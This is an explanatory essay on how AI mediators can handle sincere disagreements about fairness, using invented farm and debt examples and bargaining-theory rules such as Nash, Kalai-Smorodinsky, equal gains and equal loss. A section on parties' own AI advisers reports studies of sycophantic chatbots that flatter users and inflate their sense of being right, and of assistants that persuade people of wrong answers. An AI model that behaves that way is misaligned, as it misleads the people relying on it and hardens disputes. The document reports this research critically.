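# How AI mediators can handle sincere disagreement about what is fair

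## When both sides want a fair deal and mean different things

An AI mediator is software that helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. It is now usually built on a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from vast amounts of text. Many disputes are about facts or money, or arise from anger. But in some, both sides know the facts and want a fair settlement, and still can't agree because they have different ideas of what is fair. Economists have studied the choice between such ideas since the 1950s, mostly as mathematics. People who build AI mediators face this choice in practice, because a system that proposes terms has to pick specific ones.

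Suppose, in an invented case, that Ana and Ben own neighbouring farms that could share a new water source. Neither gets any water unless they agree on a schedule. Three schedules are workable, and the gains to Ana and Ben, in thousands of euros, are (0, 50), (40, 40) and (100, 0). They may mix schedules from season to season, in which case each farm's gain is its average across the seasons. Neither may pay the other to accept a worse schedule.

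Ben thinks both farms should gain the same amount. Ana thinks both should give up the same amount from the best outcome each could have had, which is 100 for her and 50 for him. Suppose both are sincere, and each would keep that view if they owned the other farm.

Each has a case. Ben can point out that neither farm has any of this water now and that they can get it only together, so he sees no reason for either to gain more than the other. Ana can reply that the (40, 40) schedule, which looks even to Ben, costs her 60 of her possible 100 and him only 10 of his possible 50. Both rules call for equality in euros, but Ben's equalises the farms' gains over having no water, while Ana's equalises their losses relative to their favourite schedules. Economists call Ben's rule the egalitarian solution and Ana's the equal-loss solution. *Iterated egalitarian compromise solution to bargaining problems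 and midpoint domination* (2018), which combines them, traces them to Kalai (1977) and Chun (1988).

### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes two people with "the opportunity to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". With only one way to collaborate, Ana and Ben would have nothing to argue about. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) gives the standard formal version. It consists of the set of all pairs of payoffs that some agreement could produce, and the pair the two people get if they reach no agreement, known as the disagreement point. For the farms, the disagreement point is (0, 0).

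Roth's payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. The farm example uses euros instead, and treats a thousand euros as the same gain on either farm. Ana's and Ben's rules both depend on this, because two gains can't be called equal without a common unit.

Some agreements waste water. If the farms alternate between Ana's favourite schedule and Ben's, they average (50, 25). If they run the (40, 40) schedule in three seasons out of four and the (100, 0) schedule in the fourth, they average (55, 30), and both are better off. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements from which one farm can gain more only if the other gains less. On a graph, it is a line from (0, 50) to (40, 40) and another from there to (100, 0).

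Ana and Ben can easily agree that they want to be somewhere on that frontier, but to choose a point they need a fairness standard, a principle for deciding which division is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) use the term normative disagreement for conflicts in which the parties differ over the principle for choosing among outcomes that would benefit them both. They were writing about AI systems that separate companies train and then release to deal with one another, but the idea applies equally well to farmers.

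They also explain that the trouble arises only when the problem is asymmetric. In a symmetric problem, any pair of gains the parties could reach is also possible with the gains swapped, and all the impartial standards they consider then point to the same outcome. If Ben's land could produce as much with the water as Ana's, equal gains and equal sacrifice would lead to the same division, and Ben and Ana might never discover that they held different principles.

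### Four disagreements that sound alike

Suppose Ana tells a mediator that the (40, 40) schedule is unfair to her. She could say this in at least four situations, which call for different responses.

She and Ben may disagree about facts. Perhaps Ben doubts that her farm would gain 100 under her favourite schedule, because he thinks her soil drains too fast. An agronomist or a trial season could settle that. Many disputes are largely of this kind. In the experiment in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), the buyer of a basketball jersey believes the seller sent the wrong item, and the seller maintains that the buyer misread the listing. Someone could check the listing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) treats incompatible beliefs and different notions of fairness as separate obstacles to cooperation. Greater transparency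 can help with incompatible beliefs, but Baumann points out that a clash over fairness can occur "even if everyone's payoffs are completely transparent".

Or Ana may have a self-serving bias, the sincere tendency to judge as fair whatever favours oneself. In that case she honestly believes in equal sacrifice, but would have believed just as honestly in equal gains had she owned Ben's farm. The suspicion is a natural one here, since Ana's rule leaves her better off than Ben's would, and Ben's rule is the better one for Ben. But that pattern proves little. People with unbiased convictions will also sometimes hold the one that pays them more, and a mediator who assumed bias whenever principle and interest coincided would end up dismissing a good many real convictions. (Experiments on how strong the bias is, and on what reduces it, belong with the question of how a mediator should interview the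 parties.)

A party who calls for equal sacrifice may be sincere, or she may just want more water and have noticed that equal sacrifice sounds better. A mediator can't tell which from her wording. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, codes a statement as an appeal to fairness whenever an agent uses the language of fairness to justify a plan, "regardless of whether the proposal is actually optimal or sincerely fair". A later step identifies perfunctory appeals by comparing the agent's words with what it finally did. That order seems right for human disputes too, although a mediator often has to act before there is any conduct to compare.

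The remaining possibility is the one assumed above, a sincere disagreement about what is fair. Ana accepts all of Ben's figures, would keep her rule if they traded farms, and believes what she says. Neither more data nor an appeal to honesty will change her mind. Real disputes can combine several of these possibilities. For example, a party may be sincere about the principle but exaggerate the numbers that go into it.

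### Mediators, arbitrators and their AI counterparts

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, defines a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution" on the parties. An arbitrator has that authority. *Mediation*, a guide from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, explains that an arbitrator decides by the applicable law, while the parties to a mediation decide for themselves and may use a broader range of standards, including their business interests and their future relationship.

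In mediation, Ana and Ben are free to settle on any principle they like, but nobody chooses one for them. Ana has to convince Ben, whereas in arbitration she would have to convince the tribunal. WIPO cautions that mediation may be the wrong procedure for a party that wants a neutral opinion on a question of genuine difference, or public vindication. If Ana wants someone to rule that equal sacrifice is the correct principle, she should not expect a mediator to do it.

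AI now serves as both arbitrator and mediator. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone. The developers trained it on past construction awards. The parties check its understanding of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then revises the result if necessary and issues the award. Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri* describes a commercial AI mediator, made by Dyspute.ai, that interviews each party privately and then immediately makes a non-binding settlement proposal. The parties vote to accept or reject it, can make counteroffers, and can keep voting on revised versions. A human mediator can monitor the whole file and step in. The company added that role after many testers of a fully automated version said they would feel more comfortable with a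 person involved.

"AI mediator" covers several jobs, and a given system may do only one or two of them:

- **Ask.** The system in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) prepares people before they meet by helping to identify the interests underneath their positions. Its designers compared it with a human mediator in a scenario about quarrelling roommates, and mean it to complement the person who runs the joint session.
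- **Calculate.** Given the possible outcomes and a fairness standard, a program can work out what the standard awards.
- **Draft.** *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) lists the writing of legal documents and joint agreements among the tasks of AI in online dispute resolution, a field that calls the technology a "fourth party" alongside the mediator. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for a group to endorse, does a related job.
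- **Propose.** Adri's opening offer is an example.

These jobs are easy to confuse in a chat window. "Equal sacrifice would give you this much" is a calculation, and Ben can accept the arithmetic while rejecting the principle. "I suggest this much" is a proposal, and its weight depends on how much authority the parties give the system. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a design study with student teams, recommends that people be able to tell when an AI is summarising, translating, advising or challenging, because each relies on their trust differently. Human mediators have a comparable duty under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), in which the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution forbid them to take on an additional dispute resolution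 role in the same matter without the parties' consent.

### Why "be neutral" is not yet an instruction

Telling an AI mediator to be neutral does not settle which standard of fairness it should apply. The same Model Standards define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice" and require a mediator who cannot be impartial to withdraw. This is a sensible rule about how to treat people, but a mediator with no preference between Ana and Ben could follow it and recommend either equal gains or equal sacrifice.

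Splitting the difference doesn't avoid the question of what is fair, because the mediator still has to choose which two points to split between. Meeting halfway between the parties' demands rewards whoever demands more. Giving each farm its favourite schedule in alternate seasons is the wasteful (50, 25) arrangement from earlier. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that in politics, moderate views are a position too, and inaction does not achieve neutrality either. Similarly, if a mediator stays silent while Ana and Ben are deadlocked, both farms stay dry.

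Researchers who build or test even-handed systems have had to fill this gap, and they have done so in different ways. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to act "neutral" and to guide people to a "voluntary agreement". They measured joint gains by adding the two sides' points together, and paid their human mediators a bonus that rose with the share of the potential joint gain the parties realised. (The Model Standards advise working mediators against fees that depend on the result, but do not forbid them.) The sum is a reasonable measure of how much value two people found together, and Hale and Gratch do not offer it as a theory of fairness. But a developer who tuned a mediator to raise that score would teach it to send water to whichever farm earns more from it.

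*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer to a controversial political question as the one on the Pareto frontier of approval where the two opposing sides' approval is as close to equal as possible. Ben's rule is the same, with euros in place of approval. The paper notes that one might prefer another balance, such as approval in proportion to the number of people on each side. The reason it gives for neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, which is a good reason for a widely used source of information. That reason would not persuade Ana, who disputes that equal gains should be the goal.

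*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) offers another option for AI intermediaries that propose divisions in settings such as supply contracts and legal disputes. Its benchmark is Nash's solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. For the farms, the sum, equality and product rules would select three different outcomes, and Ana's rule would select a fourth.

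The same disagreement can arise with numbers other than those in the farm example. Stastny and colleagues give a game with two cooperative outcomes, worth (4, 1) and (2, 2) to the players. The (4, 1) outcome has the larger total, and (2, 2) is better for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between them gives an expected (3, 1.5), which has the largest product of the two payoffs. They observe that each choice has a normative principle behind it, and reasonable people may differ over which principle is fair.

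Neutrality does rule out some outcomes. The same paper considers a choice between (15, 10) and (1, 11), and argues that no impartial standard would favour (1, 11). An impartial standard must rate an outcome the same after the players exchange names. The exchange turns (1, 11) into (11, 1), and both players do better than that at (15, 10). The test also rules out some outcomes for the farms. A season plan worth (20, 45) becomes (45, 20) when Ana and Ben exchange names, and the (55, 30) mixture is better for both. Applied along the frontier, the test eliminates every outcome that gives Ana less than 40. It leaves the whole line from (40, 40) to (100, 0), along which Ana's gain varies by 60,000 euros and Ben's by 40,000.

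## Finding out what each party's claim of fairness rests on

Ana and Ben had already stated their principles when they came to mediation. Most people instead bring a number and a feeling that anything less would be unfair, and they may never have put the principle behind it into words. A mediator has to find out whether the number is based on a fairness standard, and which one.

An AI mediator can find out what each party's claim of fairness rests on by interviewing the parties separately and in private. It asks each party what principle should decide the matter, then asks them to apply that principle to a case with the roles reversed. It separates what the party predicts, such as a harvest or a court's award, from what the party thinks is right. It also looks for a rule that would produce the figure the party demands. The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, most of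 them done with students and most of them decades old.

### Working back from the demand

Suppose a man dies owing Clara €100,000 and David €60,000, and leaves only €120,000. Nobody disputes either debt. The debts total €160,000, so Clara and David have to absorb a €40,000 shortfall between them.

Proportional division pays each of them the same fraction of what the man owed them, here three quarters, so Clara gets 75 and David gets 45. Equal awards pays them the same amount, here 60 each, as long as neither gets more than they were owed. Equal losses leaves each of them 20 short, so Clara gets 80 and David gets 40. Clara is almost certainly thinking of proportions if she demands 75, but probably not if she demands 80.

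But 80 fits more than one rule. Clara may reason that David has no claim to anything beyond 60, so the other 60 is hers. By the same reasoning, she has no claim beyond 100, so 20 is David's, and they should halve the 40 that they both claim. This rule, which economists call concede-and-divide, also gives Clara 80 and David 40. To find out whether Clara is using this rule or equal losses, the mediator can ask her what would be fair if the man had left only 60.

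| Rule | Estate of 120 (Clara, David) | Estate of 60 (Clara, David) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75, 45 | 37.5, 22.5 |
| Equal awards | 60, 60 | 30, 30 |
| Equal losses | 80, 40 | 50, 10 |
| Concede-and-divide | 80, 40 | 30, 30 |

Each of the four rules gives a different pair of answers. If Clara says 80 and then 45, none of the rules fits, and the mediator should ask for her reasons again.

Demands in real bargaining can be just as easy to interpret. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which two people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each player's share of the tickets set their chance of winning a prize, which was $20 for one player and $5 for the other. The $20 player argued for 50 tickets each, which makes their chances equal. The $5 player argued for 80 of the tickets,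 which gives both players an expected $4. Talks broke down more often when the $5 player knew both prizes and could therefore argue for equal expected winnings.

An opening offer is a poor guide to the rule, though, because people pad it. Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, gave 45 pairs of students in Vienna a problem much like Clara and David's. In each pair, the better scorer in a knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points and the other a claim to 830. For all but one pair, a roll of the dice then cut the budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, too little to meet both claims. The claims were no longer binding, and the students had fifteen minutes to agree on a split by computer. Either student could block a deal, and if they failed to agree, neither earned anything from the bargaining.

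Before the bargaining, each student privately wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Winners of the quiz who went on to make an opening offer had, on average, named 66.7% of the budget as the winner's fair share, which is exactly the proportional division. They asked for 71.6%. Losers who made an opening offer had named 61.1% and offered 52.4%. Equal losses would have given the winner about 70%, so a mediator who saw only the offers might have taken the winners for believers in equal losses and the losers for believers in an even split. In fact their views of what was fair were fairly close together. It seems better to ask for the fair division first, in private, and for an offer only afterwards. (Deliberate exaggeration of the fairness claim itself needs other safeguards.)

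### Asking the parties to change places

The mediator can test whether Clara would keep to her principle when it costs her money by asking what would be fair if the man had owed her 60 and David 100. Equal losses would give her 40. If she says 60, she has switched to equal awards, and her first answer more likely came from self-interest than from conviction. The mediator can test Ana the same way by swapping the farms' figures, so that her best schedule is worth 50 and Ben's is worth 100. Her rule would then leave her worse off than his would.

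Thompson and Loewenstein recount an early experiment that Messick and Sentis published in 1979. People who imagined that they had worked ten hours at a task, while someone else had earned $25 for seven hours, thought on average that they should get $35.24. This is close to the $35.71 that the same hourly rate would pay. When the roles were reversed, people thought on average that the other person should get $30.29, about halfway between equal pay and pay at the same hourly rate. Either average may mix people who wanted equal pay with people who wanted an equal rate. But reversing the roles alone changed the average wage that people thought fair by almost $5.

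This question has limits in an interview. A party gives up nothing by making a hypothetical concession, and one who sees the purpose of the question can give a consistent answer without meaning it. An inconsistent answer can also be honest. Perhaps Clara lent her money for an operation and David lent his for a sports car, and she thinks this matters. The mediator should ask her what she thinks is different about the two positions before it concludes that she is biased. It may help to ask the question early, with invented names and figures, before she has worked out which answer suits her.

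### Separating predictions from principles

People's sense of what is fair depends partly on what they expect someone else would decide. If Clara expects a court to award her 80, she may feel cheated by 75, whatever she thinks of proportional division. She and David might then agree completely about principles and still be far apart on the amount.

In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied this problem with an accident case. Each pair of participants read the same 27 pages about a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the motorcyclist was suing for $100,000. The researchers assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant at random. Both participants knew they had the same file, and knew a judge who had also read it would decide the case if they didn't settle. Plaintiffs still predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did, on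 average, and pairs whose predictions differed widely were much less likely to settle.

A 1995 experiment in the series found that impasse was more common when people knew their roles. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original. The bias also appears outside the laboratory. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found that views of fairness were biased and that this bias affected strikes.

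Asking disputants to list the weaknesses in their own case is easy and seems to help. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate the accident case for half an hour. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and the results counted toward the students' grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students first read a short note explaining that disputants tend to overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge. In the note, the researchers asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs.

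| | No list (26 pairs) | Listed own weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed, compared with one. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have picked up cues about the experiment's purpose. Still, the effect is large, and it fits older research in which asking people to consider counterarguments reduced several other biases.

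In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues found that merely telling people about self-serving bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. People who learned about it expected their opponent to have it but seemed to think they were immune. An AI mediator that explains the bias to Ana may therefore do little more than give her a new complaint about Ben. Asking her to name the weakest part of her own case seems much more useful.

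When the dispute is about a prediction, the parties could also share one forecast. In *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, Gans models two parties who start with different beliefs about how a trial would end. In the model, the difference disappears only if someone buys an AI prediction and uses it. A mediator could offer a similar prediction, based on a file that both sides have checked. But even if it forecast the judge's award perfectly, Clara could still think the law unfair, and that disagreement would need a different kind of conversation.

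### Why a biased claim can be sincere

The accident experiments are good evidence that a biased claim can be sincere. Participants earned money or grade points for guessing the judge's award accurately, so plaintiffs who inflated their guesses were giving up a reward. Posturing doesn't explain that very well. The simpler explanation is that they believed their own predictions.

Thompson and Loewenstein suggest three ways this could happen. First, people may take in the facts differently from the start. In a classic study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of the same rough football game, and the Princeton students saw the Dartmouth team commit more than twice as many fouls as their own. Second, people may remember selectively. In the second of Thompson and Loewenstein's experiments, negotiators recalled more of the facts that favoured their own side, and those with more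 lopsided memories had more lopsided views of a fair outcome. Third, people may remember everything but give more weight to the facts that help them.

Uneven weighting can affect principles as well as facts. Thompson and Loewenstein cite research suggesting that people who put less effort into a task tend to favour equal pay, while those who put in more tend to favour pay in proportion to the work. Such a person could have all the facts right and still have chosen the principle out of self-interest without noticing. That wouldn't make the principle wrong. How Ana came to like her argument about what each farm gives up doesn't affect its merit, and Ben still has to answer it.

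Sincere disagreements about fairness can be expensive even when they are small. In Thompson and Loewenstein's first experiment, 21 pairs of business students read the same five-page case, then bargained over wages as a union and a company. The union side thought a neutral third party would consider $10.61 an hour fair, on average, and management thought $10.46. The 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to the company. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike in the game cost the union $595,000 and the company more than $1.4 million. Strikes tended to last longer in pairs whose judgments of fairness were more biased toward their own sides.

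### How much disagreement survives

In the debiasing study, the remaining systematic gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero. Individual pairs still made different predictions, but the defendant's was as likely as the plaintiff's to be higher, and larger differences no longer went with slower settlements. This result is encouraging for disputes about facts, such as the size of the judge's award that participants were predicting ($30,560). It may not extend to disputes about which principle is fair, because those may have no right answer.

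Gächter and Riedl's quiz experiment comes closer to that question, and the bias there was small. Winners thought a fair arbitrator would give the winner 64.0%, and losers said 61.6%, a difference that was only weakly significant. Answers varied much more within each group, with a standard deviation of over six points. Most of the disagreement therefore had little to do with which side a student was on, and would have remained even if the bias had been completely removed.

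Some of that variation must be noise, since few people have a precise view on how to split 2,050 points. But the variation mattered for the bargaining. In 23 of the 45 pairs, the two students' fair shares added up to more than the whole budget. Pairs with incompatible views who reached agreement took 737 seconds on average, compared with 435 for pairs with compatible views. The agreements followed the old claims more closely than equal division. The winner received 60.5% on average, only 11% of agreements were even splits, and the most common outcome was the proportional one. Most of the losers thought they should get less than half, which is somewhat encouraging for a mediator.

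Disagreement persists partly because people hold different ideals about what earns a reward. Cappelen, Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden studied this in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007). Their participants chose how much to invest, received high or low rates of return by chance, and then divided what a pair had produced. Suppose one person invests 200 and gets back 800, while the other invests 100 and gets back 200. A strict egalitarian would give them 500 each. A libertarian, in the paper's terms, would let each keep what they got back. A liberal egalitarian would hold people responsible for how much they invested but not for their luck, and would divide the total in proportion to investment, about 667 and 333. The researchers found that no single ideal could account for how people divided the money.

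These experiments measured different things, so comparing them is risky. But they suggest that bias does the most harm when there is a lot of information to interpret selectively. In Thompson and Loewenstein's second experiment, adding background information made the bias worse. A quiz score and two claims leave less room for bias. If so, an AI mediator should expect its questions to narrow a dispute over a complicated accident considerably, but a dispute like Ana and Ben's only a little.

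### When each party has its own AI adviser

Parties now often discuss their case with a chatbot before they arrive. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, often sees people without lawyers get a wrong value for their case from ChatGPT during settlement talks. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store asked for $700,000, far more than the case was worth. Goddard asked where the figure came from, explained the law and suggested a lower amount. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys blame clients' use of AI for unrealistic expectations and barriers to settlement.

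An inflated prediction can turn into a view about fairness. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining* (2002), an earlier version of their study, Gächter and Riedl quote the economist John Hicks on customary wages: "what is expected is fair". A plaintiff who has spent a month expecting $700,000 may experience a reasonable offer as a loss.

The experiments on AI advice are more mixed than the courtroom stories. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user too readily. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those given a non-sycophantic one. In a preprint with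 the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their perspective less often, which is almost the opposite of asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that this design compares two kinds of AI and can't show how using either compares with using no AI. They made that comparison with 1,500 people and 30 decision tasks, including giving money away and supporting public policies. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it. Prompting the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but still didn't push people further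 apart than having no chat. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted the opposite.

The two findings are compatible. A chatbot that leans toward its user may still mention considerations the user missed, and Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when a chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments. But their participants were making individual decisions, not spending weeks building a case against someone while each side gave its chatbot a different account of events. Cheng and colleagues' experiment seems closer to a live dispute, although it too involved only a short conversation.

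Bad advice can also persuade people without flattering them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants began the final trials 95% confident in their answers on average. An assistant then argued for a wrong answer, either in a conversation or in a static hint. Participants agreed with it 42% of the time in conversations and 17% of the time with hints, or 29% overall.

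An AI mediator should therefore ask each party early whether an AI helped produce their figure, and what they told it. If Clara got her 80 from a chatbot, she can give it David's account of the facts and ask what he should demand. It may argue his side just as confidently.

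## Calculating what each fairness standard would award

Once a mediator knows which principles Ana and Ben hold, it can work out what each of them would get under each principle. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which numbers to use and how much weight to give the result is harder.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) sets out five rules for problems like this one. Two of them are Ben's equal gains and Ana's equal loss. The others are Nash's rule, picking the largest total, and an alternative to Nash's rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*.

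The rules use each farm's fallback and best case. A farm's fallback is its payoff at the disagreement point, which is 0 for both farms here. A farm's best case is the most it could get from any deal that leaves the other farm no worse off than its fallback. The best case is 100 for Ana and 50 for Ben. In the table, x and y are what Ana and Ben get, f and g are their fallbacks, and a and b are their best cases.

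| Rule | Point on the Pareto frontier | Award (Ana, Ben) | Seasons on Ana's favourite schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | x − f = y − g | 40, 40 | none |
| Nash | (x − f)(y − g) is largest | 50, 33.3 | 1 in 6 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (x − f)/(a − f) = (y − g)/(b − g) | 57.1, 28.6 | 2 in 7 |
| Equal loss | a − x = b − y | 70, 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Largest total | x + y is largest | 100, 0 | all |

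In the remaining seasons the farms use the (40, 40) schedule. All five awards lie on the line from (40, 40) to (100, 0), where Ben loses 2 for every 3 that Ana gains, so y = (200 − 2x)/3. Ana's rule also requires 100 − x = 50 − y, which gives (70, 20). For Nash's rule, the product x(200 − 2x)/3 is largest when x is 50.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each farm the same percentage of its best case, which is 57.1% in this example. Nash's product is less intuitive, but percentages help explain it too. At (50, 33.3), a small change that raises Ana's gain by 1% lowers Ben's by 1%. At (40, 40), raising Ana's gain by 1% lowers Ben's by only 0.67%, so the product can still grow.

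### Why Nash's axioms leave only one rule

Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down some general properties that any acceptable rule should have, now called axioms, and proved that only one rule has them all. There are four:

- Efficiency: the parties never settle on a deal if another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: in a symmetric problem, where the parties could swap any possible pair of gains, they gain equally.
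- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one party's scale does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: taking away options that the rule did not choose does not change its choice.

The farm example shows how the proof works. If Ben had a better favourite schedule, worth (0, 66.7), the frontier would be a straight line from there to (100, 0), passing through (40, 40). We can then measure Ana's gains in units of 50 and Ben's in units of 33.3, so that each farm's favourite schedule is worth 2 to it and the frontier is all pairs that add up to 2. This problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency together require (1, 1). By scale invariance, this is the same deal as (50, 33.3) in thousands of euros.

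Next, we remove Ben's pretend schedule, which brings back the real problem. The (50, 33.3) deal is still available, so by independence it must still be the choice. The same steps work for any bargaining problem in which the parties can mix agreements. If we choose units that turn the point with the largest product into (1, 1), no available pair can add up to more than 2, because moving slightly from (1, 1) toward such a pair would give a larger product.

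Roth later reached the same result without assuming efficiency, by requiring that each party do better than it would with no deal. Independence is the axiom that people dispute. Nash argued that two people who would accept a deal as fair from a large set of options should be willing to promise not to look outside a smaller set that contains it. William Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, calls the axiom contraction independence because he thinks the usual name prejudges whether the lost options were irrelevant. He notes that Nash later had misgivings, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that a loss of options can be biased against one party, who might then deserve an adjustment. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, see no powerful argument for the axiom and attribute much of the rule's popularity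 to its being easy to compute. That seems a little harsh, since Nash's argument is a good one when neither party has any reason to care about the lost options.

### What each rival gives up

Under (50, 33.3), Ana and Ben each give up half of their best case in the pretend problem. In the real problem, where Ben's better schedule is unavailable, he gives up only a third of his best case, while Ana still gives up half of hers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains, Kalai and Smorodinsky reject independence because it ignores how much each party sacrifices relative to what it could have had. Their rule would also give (50, 33.3) in the pretend problem, but it would give (57.1, 28.6) in the real one.

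Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with a monotonicity axiom, which requires that neither party lose when new options leave both best cases unchanged. Suppose an engineer finds a fourth schedule, worth (80, 25). Both best cases stay the same, and for any gain of Ana's between 40 and 100, Ben can now have more than before. Nash's rule nevertheless cuts Ben's award from 33.3 to 27.5 and raises Ana's from 50 to 73.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule moves from (57.1, 28.6) to (62.9, 31.4), so both farms benefit. It is the only rule that satisfies monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance.

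*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes a middle position, which applies independence only when both parties' best cases stay the same. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both satisfy this version.

Ben's rule is based on a stronger requirement that new options never leave anyone worse off, even when they improve the other party's best possible outcome. Suppose the farms first knew only the (0, 50) and (40, 40) schedules, then discovered the one that is best for Ana.

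| Rule | Ben's award before the discovery | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 40 | 40 |
| Nash | 40 | 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 41.7 | 28.6 |
| Equal loss | 42 | 20 |
| Largest total | 40 | 0 |

Ben could fairly complain that good news about a joint project should not halve his share. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives Kalai's proof that equal gains is the only rule that meets this demand, treats the parties symmetrically, satisfies a weak form of efficiency, and does not depend on where each party's scale has its zero. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the result to larger groups. Equal gains is not scale invariant, because it needs a common unit. It meets only the weak form of efficiency because it can give one party less than they could have had without taking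 anything from the other.

Ana's rule gives up scale invariance, independence and the stronger form of monotonicity because she thinks a fair deal should require both farms to sacrifice the same number of euros, not the same percentage. *Axiomatizations of the equal-loss and weighted equal-loss bargaining solutions* (2017) shows that hers is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the weaker monotonicity axiom and a further condition called concavity. Equal loss therefore has a mathematical basis much like those of the other standards, and the mediator can't dismiss it as special pleading.

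Choosing the largest total satisfies efficiency and independence, but not scale invariance or either form of monotonicity. It appeals to people who think a euro counts the same whoever receives it. As Kıbrıs points out, it also does not depend on fallbacks. It can therefore leave someone worse off than with no deal, unless the mediator excludes such outcomes first. Here it leaves Ben with nothing, so he would have no reason to sign.

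Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a relative of this rule. When an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two people, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both call for a coin toss. But under the standard theory of rational choice, a gamble can't be better than both of the outcomes it might produce, so Peitler concludes that neither rule describes a rational arbitrator. He instead divides each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, then adds the results. Ana's favourite schedule scores 1 + 0, Ben's scores 0 + 1, and the (40, 40) schedule scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. So this version of "do the most good overall" picks the schedule Ben asked for, while the earlier version gives Ana everything.

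### Which rules need comparable gains

The two versions differ over whether a thousand euros matters as much to Ana as to Ben. So far the example has assumed that it does. Suppose instead that Ana is so much richer that a thousand euros matters half as much to her as to Ben, and that both of them accept this. The mediator would then halve all of Ana's figures before applying a rule, and convert the answer back into euros.

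| Rule | Award if euros count equally | Award if Ana's count half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 40, 40 | 57.1, 28.6 |
| Nash | 50, 33.3 | 50, 33.3 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 57.1, 28.6 | 57.1, 28.6 |
| Equal loss | 70, 20 | 57.1, 28.6 |
| Largest total | 100, 0 | 40, 40 |

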